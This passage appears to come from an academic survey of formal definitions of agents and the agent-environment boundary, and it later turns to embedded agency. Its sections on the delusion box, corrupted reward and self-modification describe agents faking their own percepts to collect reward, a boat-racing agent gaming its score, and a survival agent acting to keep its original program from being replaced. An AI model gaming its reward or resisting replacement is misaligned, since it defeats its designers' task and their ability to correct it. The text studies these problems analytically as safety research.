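The historical rule suits a buyer comparing arms with different motors, while the control rule suits a programmer who has to work with the arm as it is. But the historical rule depends on the order of purchase. If the workshop already owns the arm and only installs a new program, the arm belongs to the environment because it was there first. Goodwin admits that the boundary may be harder to draw for software agents, though he thinks the problem is mostly academic.

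The control rule is weak in a different way, because a strict reading leaves little inside the agent except the choice of voltages. A program usually cannot rewrite its own learning method at will, so even that method falls outside the agent. Sutton and Barto apply the rule less strictly. They say that in practice the designer sets the boundary by selecting the states, actions and rewards of a particular task. In another of their examples, a program for a vat of bacteria chooses target temperatures and stirring rates, and lower-level controllers run the heaters and motors. Those controllers are part of the program's environment, although each could be an agent in a task of its own.

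An exercise in the book asks whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one boundary between agent and environment over another, or whether the choice is free. In its example of a driver, the actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles or the choice of where to go.

### What moving the line changes

Moving the boundary between agent and environment sometimes changes only the description. The umbrella agent's expected capability is 0.97 rather than 1 only because its motor may be dead when it rains. If the motor was in the house before anyone built the agent, it belongs to the environment. The definition of capability keeps both the effectors and the environment fixed, so the figure is still 0.97, but the missing 0.03 is now due to a difficult environment rather than a fault in the agent.

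Other moves of the boundary change the numbers. Suppose the umbrella's sensor is a camera plus a program that labels each image "wet" or "dry". The labels are right 80 per cent of the time, but a better program could recognise rain in every image. If the labelling program is part of the mechanism, the controller receives only the labels, and the best controller scores 0.79. If the program is part of the controller, the percept is the image, and the best controller scores 0.97. An agent that never opens the umbrella scores 0.70 either way. In the first case, that agent's sensors account for a loss of 0.18 and its controller for 0.09, while in the second its controller accounts for the whole 0.27.

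The same choice arises in machine learning. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that researchers can formulate the same learning problem in different ways, depending on where they put a pre-processing step. For example, the agent could include all of a neural network that processes observations, or only its last few layers.

### The part that breaks off

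Goodwin asks whether a piece that breaks off a robot is still part of the agent, and whether the remaining robot is the same agent as before. He leaves both questions open, but his definitions partly answer them.

By the historical rule, a broken gripper stays part of the agent because the builder added it. The effects function gives a more useful test, because it does not take the WORLD as an input. If the gripper has its own battery and radio and still closes on command while lying on the floor, it must be in the configuration, because otherwise the function could not produce the closing movement. If the gripper no longer responds to commands, the designer can move it to the WORLD. This does not affect the agent's success, because the external chronicle records the WORLD and the configuration together.

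The remaining robot is still the same agent, because the loss changes its configuration and not its functions.

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, also use Z notation and a broad version of the same notion of configuration, but their definitions lead to a different answer. They describe a thing by its attributes, which include its body and position, and by the set of actions it can perform. An agent's attributes may change during its life, but its set of actions may not. A robot that loses its only gripper becomes a different agent because it can no longer grip. So does a robot whose battery runs flat, since it can then do little more than support things or weigh them down.

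### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno wanted to separate agents from autonomous agents, because people used the two terms interchangeably. They define three levels:

- an object has attributes and possible actions;
- an agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to bring about;
- an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can generate goals.

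Greed is a motivation, for example, and robbing a bank is a goal that greed might generate. Luck and d'Inverno's second 1995 paper, *Structuring a Z Specification to Provide a Formal Framework*, starts one level lower, defining the environment as a collection of attributes and an object as a cluster of these that we pick out and credit with some abilities. The boundary is therefore part of the description from the start.

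An agent's goal can belong to someone else. A cup on a table is an object, but it becomes an agent when a person uses it to hold coffee. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of tea in a café has to judge whether the cup is still serving a customer, and removes it if not. Agents can take their goals from other agents, so the chain must start with agents that generate their own, which Luck and d'Inverno call autonomous.

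The table compares three definitions. Legg and Hutter define an agent as any policy, so we have to choose a thing's input and output before we can apply their definition to it.

| Thing | Goodwin | Legg and Hutter | Luck and d'Inverno |
|---|---|---|---|
| stone on a beach | no agent, since nobody created it for a task | agent that always sends the same command | object |
| stone used to hammer in tent pegs | no agent, for the same reason | same agent as before | agent |
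| thermostat in use | agent | agent | agent, but not autonomous |
| remote-controlled toy car in use | agent with a very simple controller | agent | agent, but not autonomous |

Legg and Hutter define an agent so broadly that a stone counts as one. The stone even has a universal intelligence above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. This breadth isn't a problem for them because they want to rank agents, and a stone ranks low.

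In the toy car example, what counts as the agent depends on where the boundary is drawn. The child existed before the car, so by the historical rule the car is the agent and the child is part of its environment. The radio signals are percepts, and a controller with a single state turns each one into a command for the motors. By the control rule, the child is the agent and the car is part of the environment, because the child can press any button but the car cannot choose its motor commands. We could also treat the child and the car as one agent, with the child as the person at Goodwin's control panel. However, the child watches the car directly, so the agent's sensors would have to include the child's eyes.

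Luck and d'Inverno's hierarchy has no separate controller. An agent's choice of action can depend on its goals, its percepts and the environment, including features it does not perceive. A cup can therefore be an agent without any percepts. For the same reason, the hierarchy cannot show whether a failure is due to poor sensors or a poor controller.

The definition of autonomy is also a weak test. Formally, it requires only a non-empty set of motivations, and "motivation" is a primitive type with no inner structure. A designer could therefore satisfy the definition by listing "comfort" as a thermostat's motivation. Luck and d'Inverno's prose account excludes the thermostat because it does not generate its own goals, but they leave the question of how motivations generate goals to later work.

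### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant treats the boundary as one of several ways to describe the same set of possible worlds. He lists Hutter's agent model, game theory and Judea Pearl's work on causality among the idea's sources in his slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020). A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the environment's options. Each cell contains the world that results from that pair of options. Hutter's model fits this form if the rows are deterministic policies, the columns are deterministic environments and the cells are histories.

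In Garrabrant's simplest example, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the environment decides the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The agent can ensure a property of the world if some row has that property in every cell, and can prevent it if some row has it in no cell. A property is controllable if the agent can both ensure and prevent it. In this table, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure that it stays dry by carrying the umbrella. But it cannot ensure that it gets wet, so staying dry is not controllable.

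A property is observable if the agent can make any choice depend on it. For any two options a and b, the agent must have an option that gives the same world as a when the property holds and as b when it does not. Rain is not observable here because the table has no row for "carry in rain, leave in sun". Adding that row and its opposite, "leave in rain, carry in sun", makes rain observable and also gives the agent control over whether the umbrella matches the weather.

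In this framework, adding a single column can remove all of an agent's control. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every row in that column leads to the same world. The agent then controls nothing, because it cannot prevent any property that the meteor world has or ensure any property that the meteor world lacks.

No property can be both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one option. Suppose that in some column, option a leads to a world with property P, and option b leads to a world without it. If P were observable, there would be an option "b if P, otherwise a". If this option led to a world with P in that column, it would have to match b, which lacks P. If it led to a world without P, it would have to match a, which has P. Neither is possible, so an observable property must hold in every world of a column or in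 none. A controllable property always holds in one row and never holds in another, so every column contains both a world with it and a world without it.

This seems to conflict with ordinary control loops, since a thermostat both changes the room's temperature and measures it. The conflict arises because one table covers the whole run. Suppose the thermostat sends a command, reads the resulting temperature and sends a second command. If we move the first command into the columns, the agent no longer controls that temperature, and its second command can depend on it.

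### Moving the line within a table

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, call this kind of move "externalizing". It takes part of the agent's choice and gives it to the environment. The umbrella's motor is an example:

| | Motor works | Motor dead |
|---|---|---|
| Send "open" | open | closed |
| Send nothing | closed | closed |

With the motor's condition in the columns, the agent can ensure that the umbrella stays closed, but cannot ensure that it opens. If we move the motor's condition into the rows, there are four options and a single column. One option, "send 'open' with a working motor", now ensures that the umbrella opens, so the agent controls whether it opens. But this description also lets the agent choose whether its motor works. A frame assumes that the agent can freely choose any row, which suggests drawing the boundary where Sutton and Barto do.

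A frame can also represent the designer's choice. The earlier table of umbrella controllers and initial states becomes a frame over the utilities 0 and 1 if we transpose it so that each controller is a row. A row of 1s would be a successful agent. In this frame, an agent is perceptive in Goodwin's sense if the designer can ensure success by choosing a controller. It is capable if the designer can ensure success once rows are added for every other sensor.

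Garrabrant and colleagues define two operations that delete parts of a table. "Committing" removes rows, for example when the designer decides to keep the present sensor, and "assuming" removes columns. If we assume that the umbrella's motor works, no controller with the present sensor has a row of 1s, but a controller with a perfect sensor does. Under that assumption, the agent is capable but not perceptive.

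Frames also avoid some of the difficulty in the textbook's driving exercise. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's first post on the subject, raises the similar question of whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. The answer matters less in a frame, because an agent that can ensure one thing can also ensure everything that follows from it. If pressing the pedal always speeds up the car, the driver controls both.

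A frame does not establish whether something is an agent. We can write a one-row table for a stone, which has only one option. The stone controls nothing, but every property is observable to it because it has no pair of options that would require a third, conditional one. The post allows this odd result and explains that "observable" means only that choices can depend on a property. We can also exchange the rows and columns, which makes the weather the agent and the umbrella's owner the environment. The theory has no probabilities yet, so it cannot express degrees of control, such as when a motor works nine times out of ten.

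### Agents as patterns in a Markov chain

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, does not assume an agent at the start. If the same laws of physics determine everything that happens everywhere, it is unclear what distinguishes a region that contains an agent from one that does not. Biehl studies this problem in small artificial universes called multivariate Markov chains, in which variables change in discrete steps and the probabilities of their next values depend only on their present ones. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, is one such universe.

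The first task is to find the things that could be agents. Biehl considers patterns in space and time, each of which fixes the values of certain variables at certain steps. A pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To test this, divide the pattern into parts and calculate

log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) · p(part 2) · …) ].

The pattern is an entity if the result is positive for every possible division.

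One of Biehl's test systems has two independent variables that never change. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each one at the start. The pattern "the first variable is 1 at step 0 and at step 1" has probability ½, and so does each of its two parts. Dividing the pattern's probability by the product of its parts' probabilities and taking the logarithm gives log₂(½ / ¼) = 1, so the pattern is an entity. Adding "the second variable is 0 at step 0" gives a larger pattern with probability ¼. Splitting this pattern by variable gives log₂(¼ / ¼) = 0, so it is not an entity.

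Judging whole patterns avoids a problem with methods that find structures at each step and then match them from one step to the next. In the Game of Life, a glider is a small shape that travels across the grid. When two gliders collide, these methods may not be able to determine which of them, if either, survives. A glider also consists of different cells at different times, whereas the usual model of an agent and its environment uses the same variables for the agent throughout.

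Biehl then defines action and perception for any chosen set of entities. An entity acts if another possible entity in the same surroundings would continue differently, so that the surroundings alone do not determine what it does next. To find an entity's perceptions, we keep its past fixed, vary its surroundings and group the surroundings that have the same effect on how it continues.

The thermostat, with its stored bit and its limits of 20 and 22 degrees, illustrates both definitions. At 21 degrees the bit keeps its current value, whether "on" or "off", so the temperature does not determine the next value, and the thermostat acts. When the bit is "on", temperatures up to 22 leave it on and higher ones turn it off, so the thermostat has two perceptions at that moment, even if its thermometer can give a hundred different readings.

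A stone that stores heat also passes both tests. In air at 15 degrees, a hot stone will be warmer at the next step than a cold one, and a change in the air's temperature affects the later temperature of either stone. Requiring an agent to be an entity does not exclude such cases, since Biehl notes that soap bubbles also meet that condition. Requiring it to pursue goals should exclude them, but the thesis does not define goal pursuit. Searching a large system for entities is also infeasible without substantial approximations, because the number of patterns and possible divisions grows so quickly with the system's size.

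### Is agency relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about how to describe the system. They start from a common account in which an agent has four properties, and argue that each property depends on a choice that the system does not determine.

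First, an agent needs a boundary. A person who feels the way with a stick could include the stick or not.

Second, an agent must be the source of its own actions. Whether a system meets this condition in a causal model depends on which variables the model contains. If the toy car's model includes the child's handset, the handset causes the car's movements, but the car may look like the source if the model starts at its radio receiver.

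Third, an agent must have a goal, but any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its aim, and a stone could have the goal of rolling downhill. A precise version of this problem appears in work on inferring rewards from behaviour, where a reward that is always zero is consistent with anything an agent does, because every policy earns the maximum. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

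Fourth, an agent must adapt. A policy that gives a fixed command for each percept adapts if any change of command counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself must change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame because each part of agency does. They call the argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to future work.

The conclusion covers every measurement of agency, but the four supporting claims concern only "nearly all" agents, "many" systems or the existence of certain cases. All four could be true even if a person were an agent in every plausible frame and a stone in none. We would still need a frame to make the measurement, but that does not make agency itself relative, just as needing a unit to measure a table's length does not make the length relative.

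Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that agency is relative. Suppose someone turns a thermostat's dial from 20 to 23 degrees. Ascribing the goal "match the dial" to a working thermostat predicts that it will turn the heating on. If a broken thermostat always sends the same signal, that description predicts everything a goal would, and is simpler. This is a reason to ascribe a goal to the working thermostat but not to the broken one. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

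*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) develops this idea by comparing how different sciences describe the same systems. One example is a slime mould that finds the shortest route through a maze. A control theorist models it as a network of feedback loops and predicts that it will not improve from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist models it as a collection of cooperating parts with local goals and predicts that it will adapt to new disturbances. Experiments can test these predictions and so help to choose between the models. But Hallgren finds that different models do better in different situations, so the best one still depends on what one wants to predict.

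When a machine was built for a purpose, the builder's intentions are another reason to prefer one frame. A thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees fails at its task of following the dial, however well it achieves some goal that an observer could invent for it. Goodwin's definitions rely on this kind of information because they take the task as given. They are less useful for a slime mould, which has no builder.

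Abel and colleagues do not provide rules for converting between reference frames, like those that let physicists reconcile different measurements of a train's speed. Cartesian frames provide some rules for moving the boundary. Externalizing, for example, turns a table with the motor inside the agent into one with the motor outside. But Cartesian frames have no operation for converting between different views of a system's goals, because the tables contain only what an agent could do, not what it is trying to achieve.

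## When the world can change the mechanism or the controller

In Goodwin's model, the world can damage an agent's body but not its controller. The controller's memory changes only when the controller updates it, and the control function never changes. AIXI's policy is equally safe, because the environment can only send it percepts. A real robot lacks this protection because its memory and program are stored in chips that can overheat and that its own arm may be able to reach.

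### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, begin with the sensors. They divide AIXI's environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", through which every observation passes on its way to the agent. The agent's command has two parts, an ordinary command for the inner environment and a program d for the box. If the inner environment sends the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

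o = d(oᵉ).

At first d returns every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it at any step.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever its thermometer reads 21 degrees, and one of its commands makes the thermometer display 21 whatever the temperature. The agent can then earn the full reward in a freezing room. In Goodwin's terms, the box's current program is part of the configuration, so *perceive* is still a fixed function. Success at a task depends on the external chronicle, which records the room's actual temperature, so this agent fails the task of keeping the room warm even though it receives the maximum reward.

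Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utilities:

- a reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward in its latest percept;
- a goal-seeking agent, which gains utility once its observations match a goal, and more if this happens sooner;
- a prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility for every percept it predicts correctly;
- a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can.

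They argue that the first three will use the box. Let p be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to having a box, and let r be the average reward per step it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least p, because a working box can supply a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), which allows for a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

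The goal-seeking agent needs even less confidence, because each step of delay halves its utility. If three false observations would match the goal and reaching it without the box takes ten steps, the box is better once p exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent can program the box to produce an easily predicted sequence.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no such use for the box. A program that the agent wrote gives it no information about the inner environment, where most of the remaining uncertainty lies. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence. But a designer cannot give it a task, since it would open an umbrella, for example, only if it expected to learn something by doing so.

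Ring and Orseau present most of these claims as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. The claim about knowledge-seeking covers an agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

### Utility calculated from a model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) keeps the delusion box but changes the agent's utility function. The agent first learns a model of its environment from the history, then calculates utility from variables in the model instead of from its percepts.

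In one of his examples, the environment contains a variable that works like a switch. It moves to a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent observes the switch and earns 1 whenever it predicts the next position correctly. It can be certain of three predictions out of four and has to guess the other, so it averages 0.875. If it leaves the delusion box on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. False observations cannot raise its utility, because the utility depends on the switch in the model and not on the observation.

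Hibbard's general argument is that such an agent needs accurate estimates of the environment's state, so it has to keep observing it. He notes an exception for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations. Similarly, an agent that has seen the switch's new position loses nothing by turning the box on until the next random move. The argument therefore removes the agent's reason to deceive itself, but does not give it a reason to observe at every step.

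Goodwin's deliberative controller already works in much the same way. If a plan involves faking the thermometer reading and letting the room freeze, the controller predicts chronicles in which the room freezes, and so predicts that the plan will fail. But Goodwin's definitions assume a fixed model and a task written in that model's terms, whereas Hibbard's agent has to learn the model and then find the objects of its task in it.

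This search can go wrong. A designer might specify a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, but the learned model may contain nothing that matches "John Smith", or several things that do. Hibbard concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that his method also requires an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one will have simpler problems than self-deception. For example, it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

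### Corrupted reward

An agent can receive a false reward without intending to. In a boat-racing game, a learning agent discovered that it could earn a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets again and again, although it lost every race. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat programming mistakes, faulty sensors and deliberate tampering as a single problem. Their model gives each state s a true reward R(s) and adds a corruption function C. The agent receives

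observed reward = C(s, R(s)),

but the true reward determines how well it has done. When we absorbed the mechanism into AIXI's environment, we assumed that the reward always reached the controller intact. The function C drops that assumption.

If the corruption function C can be any function, no agent can do well in general. The proof pairs each environment with a reversed one. In a run of 100 rewards between 0 and 1, for example, the best policy might earn a true total of 90 and the worst 10. The reversed environment replaces every true reward R with 1 − R and changes C so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it behaves the same way. A policy that earned 90 in the first environment therefore earns 10 in the second, where the best possible total is again 90.

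A policy that earns 50 falls 40 short of the best possible total in both environments. Any other policy falls short by more than 40 in one of them. The largest possible shortfall is 80, so every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half the maximum. Everitt and colleagues prove that this lower bound holds for every class of environments that allows all true rewards and all corruption functions.

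For this agent, the best policy in one environment is the worst in the other, whereas the mirrored robot had the same best policies in both of its worlds.

A designer therefore has to assume something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are safe, such as those where the robot is back in its laboratory, and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. Ordinary methods can still fail under these assumptions. Even in easy environments without traps, agents that maintain probabilities for the possible corruptions and try to compensate can do almost as badly as the worst policy.

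One partial remedy is to give the agent other information about the true reward, such as a person's behaviour, from which it can infer what the person wants. This information can also mislead, since the agent may misread a supervisor's actions in some state and conclude that the state is much more desirable than it is. Another remedy is to have the agent pick at random from the states with high observed reward instead of always choosing the highest. If one of 100 such states is corrupt, a random choice has a 1% chance of landing on it, whereas an agent that always takes the maximum may go there every time. The method depends on good states being much more common than corrupt ones.

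In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard proposes a different safeguard, in which the agent learns a model of how it calculates future values so that it does not corrupt the source of its rewards.

### Memory as part of the world

AIXI has a perfect record of everything it has ever received and sent. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, which can therefore alter it. We can add this to Goodwin's time step by letting the function consequence decide what the memory actually contains:

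1. p = perceive(x)
2. (c, s′) = control(p, s)
3. i = effects(c, configuration of x)
4. (x′, s″) = consequence(x, i, s′)

The controller tries to store s′, but at the next step it finds s″. In Goodwin's original model, the two are always the same.

The percept-command interface still works after this change if we move the boundary so that the controller's percept is the pair (p, s) and its command is the pair (c, s′). The controller then has no memory of its own, like the umbrella agent that used a lamp to remember the last reading. However, part of each percept is now a record of the past that may be false.

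Orseau and Ring show that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. For example, suppose an agent acts twice and earns a reward of 1 if it sends "go" exactly once. It receives the same percept both times, and the environment erases the agent's memory in between. A deterministic controller sends the same command both times and earns nothing, while one that tosses a coin each time succeeds with probability ½. Goodwin's controller is deterministic, so it would have to use a coin in the WORLD. With a reliable memory, the agent could send "go" first and "stay" second.

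### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A designer might worry that an agent with access to its own program would give itself an easier goal. For example, an agent that has to keep a room at 21 degrees could change its goal so that any temperature satisfies it.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless exactly when the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and evaluates them with its current utility function. Such an agent predicts that its easygoing successor would let the room go cold, which is a bad result by its current standard. The change would look perfect if the agent used the successor's standard instead, and an agent that didn't anticipate the consequences might make the change without seeing any drawback.

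Hibbard proves a related result about an agent that chooses both a command and the program that will choose its next command. The agent changes its program only if the new one has a strictly higher value. It never does change it, because whatever the next percept is, the present program would choose the best command and the best successor program, so no other program can have a higher value.

The proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the program. Orseau and Ring had already let the environment read the program, but not write it, in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). They recount in their paper on the delusion box that these agents were "mortal" because they could change themselves into something that no longer pursued its utility.

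The delusion-box paper then lets the environment write the agent's program as well. At each step, the agent proposes a program to run next, and the environment returns the one the agent will actually run. Ring and Orseau also introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

They argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can become equivalent to this survival agent. In their simplified case, the only possible replacement for the agent's program is a "simpleton" that always sends the same command and sets the box to output zero. The reward is 1 at every step while the original program is intact and 0 at every step after it is replaced, so the total reward depends only on how long the original program survives, whatever task the designer intended.

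The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can benefit from the box only by replacing their observations, which they may need to avoid danger. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify the reward alone and still receive the rest of the percept. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before using the box.

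Avoiding replacement can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose the command 0 deletes the program for one step, and the environment then restores it. Once the survival agent considers this likely enough, it never sends 0 again. If the command later becomes harmless, the agent does not find out. AIXI has the same problem when its weights make a harmless command look disastrous.

### An environment that computes the agent

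A model may put the memory and the program inside the world but leave the machine that runs the program outside it. In Ring and Orseau's model, that machine is an infinitely fast oracle. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the oracle in two stages.

In the first stage, called space embedding, the oracle still runs the program, but the agent and the environment share the space that holds the program and the memory. The environment can write an observation into this space and read a command from it, so the model needs no separate symbols for percepts and commands.

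The environment can also treat two agents that send the same commands differently. For every program there is an environment that detects it, always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other program a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. Here an agent's score can depend on its program, whereas Υ depends only on its policy.

In the second stage, called space-time embedding, the environment also performs the agent's computation. Let π₁ be the string of bits with which the designers start the agent, and let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of a record of these contents is

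V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here ρ gives the probability of the next contents, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The V on the right applies the same formula to the following step, so V(π₁) is the expected weighted sum of all later utilities. The best agent is

π* = argmax(π₁ : ℓ(π₁) ≤ l) V(π₁)

where l is the largest number of bits that the designers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the initial string, and the agent may grow afterwards.

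Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern in the square, its "heart", survives. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart. Suppose the steps after the first have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If the initial string does nothing, the heart survives each step with probability 0.5, so the string's value is 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 0.33. If the string builds a shield, the heart survives each step with probability 0.9, and the value is about 0.82. The shield is the better choice if its description fits into l bits.

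We can compare this measure term by term with universal intelligence, Υ. Legg and Hutter build the weighting over time into the rewards. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, writes Υ with a separate weight for each time step, and these weights correspond to γₜ.

| | Υ | Space-time embedded measure |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | a policy π, which maps histories to commands | an initial string π₁ of at most l bits |
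| Possible worlds | all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1 | whatever ρ covers, which may be all computable environments or a model of our own world |
| Weights of the worlds | 2^(−K(μ)) | the prior weights in ρ, which can include the designers' knowledge |
| What happens at each step | the policy sends a command and receives a percept | the environment turns the agent's present contents into the next |
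| Source of value | rewards in the percepts | the utility u, which the agent need not contain or receive |
| Limit on total value | the rewards in each environment add up to at most 1 | the weights γₜ add up to 1 |
| Computing time | unlimited | as much as the environment provides |
| Damage to the agent | impossible | part of ρ |

The new measure also resembles Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, in which a designer looks for the best program for a given machine. Under the new measure, though, the machine is part of the world, so the agent may be able to improve or break it.

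There is no longer a percept-command interface. The contents πₜ only describe the part of the world that determines the utility, and that part can be the whole environment. For example, the utility could be the number of live cells on the entire grid. Goodwin's external chronicle also records states of the world rather than signals, so his way of judging success still works here. However, we can no longer ask whether an agent has adequate sensors, because nothing in the formula identifies the sensors.

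Orseau and Ring admit that their framework may be a step backward for narrow AI, since it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. They also acknowledge that we know far too little about ρ, the universe we live in. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) object that the framework makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

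The definition also leaves it to the designers to find an agent that can reason about itself. It selects the best initial string by evaluating each one from outside, however that string works. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, study agents that approve a change to themselves only after finding a proof about it. If the system these agents use to reason about their successors is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent, and the agents may approve obviously bad changes. If it is too weak, they cannot approve even obviously good ones.

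### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter make a much smaller change to AIXI. In "joint AIXI", the candidate programs produce the agent's commands as well as its percepts, so the hypotheses have to account for the agent's own behaviour too.

Unlike ordinary AIXI, joint AIXI treats its own commands as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about an umbrella agent. Under the first, the agent opens its umbrella with probability 0.9 and receives a reward of 1 whatever it does. Under the second, it opens the umbrella with probability 0.1 and receives nothing whatever it does. Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either command. For joint AIXI, "open" would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and "close" would lower it to 0.1. It therefore expects a reward of 0.9 from "open" and 0.1 from "close", even though the command doesn't affect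 the reward under either hypothesis.

Evidential decision theory evaluates choices in this way, by how good it would be to learn that the agent had made them. Causal decision theory evaluates choices only by their effects.

Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns one of the simplest possible environments, which returns each command, 0 or 1, as the reward. AIXI's usual mixture gives the true percepts at least some fixed positive probability, however long the history becomes. Under joint AIXI's mixture, that probability tends to zero for at least one sequence of commands, and the mixture fails to learn that the reward copies the command.

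This result requires two assumptions. First, an adversary chooses an uncomputable sequence of commands. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so possibly none of them describes its behaviour correctly. Second, the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. After a certain history, it might give the symbol 0 a probability of 0.6 and the symbol 1 a probability of 0.2, leaving 0.2 for no further output.

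Normalising the mixture changes these two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. If the environment is computable, deterministic and never stops sending percepts, the probability that the normalised mixture gives to the true next percept tends to 1, even if an adversary chooses the commands. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but they leave the question open.

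Neither result shows whether joint AIXI would behave well or badly. The negative result relies on the troublesome sequence of commands, which joint AIXI's policy may never produce. The positive result covers predictions along the history that actually occurs, not the consequences of commands the agent never sends.

Joint AIXI keeps the percept-command interface. Commands and percepts still alternate, and nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy. The agent believes that its commands come from the same source as its percepts, but the formal model still computes them separately.

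Wyeth and Hutter prefer another approach, reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It gives the hypotheses access to an oracle that lets them describe agents as powerful as the one using them. The agent can then be one of its own hypotheses, so there is no reason to treat its commands as an adversary's. A computer can also approximate such an agent increasingly well over time. The theory's main weakness is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it's unclear how it applies to an agent that improves its own program.

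### Agents that may meet copies of themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also has agents predict their own commands, but it mainly studies a world with several agents. It replaces environments with "universes", each describing an agent together with everything around it. An agent's beliefs about itself can then affect its beliefs about others.

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Suppose each receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 1 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent always does better by defecting if the other agent's command is independent of its own. Let p be the probability that the two send the same command. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.6p and defecting has one of 0.2p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above about 0.71. For exact copies in the same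 situation, p is 1, so an agent that reasons evidentially cooperates.

This similarity follows from the agents' preference for short programs, so they do not have to assume it. Suppose a program for an agent takes 1,000 bits. Adding an unrelated agent of the same size takes about another 1,000 bits, but adding a copy might take only 20 bits for an instruction to reuse the program. The universe with the copy therefore starts with far greater weight.

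The difficult part is finding a set of hypotheses that contains the truth, because each agent's best policy depends on what it believes about the other. If we add the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses, the second agent's best policy may change to one that the first has not considered. Adding that policy to the first agent's hypotheses can then change the first agent's policy. The paper proves that there is a prediction method that avoids this circularity and can reason about universes whose agents use the same method. Agents that use this method come to predict one another correctly, and each ends up with a policy close to the best response to its own beliefs.

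This removes the main obstacle for joint AIXI, which was that the true history came from outside its hypotheses. It does not settle whether agents should reason evidentially. In the umbrella example, evidential reasoning made a command that had no effect look valuable. The paper's argument for such reasoning relies on cases where the agents really are similar, so that one agent's decision is good evidence about the other's.

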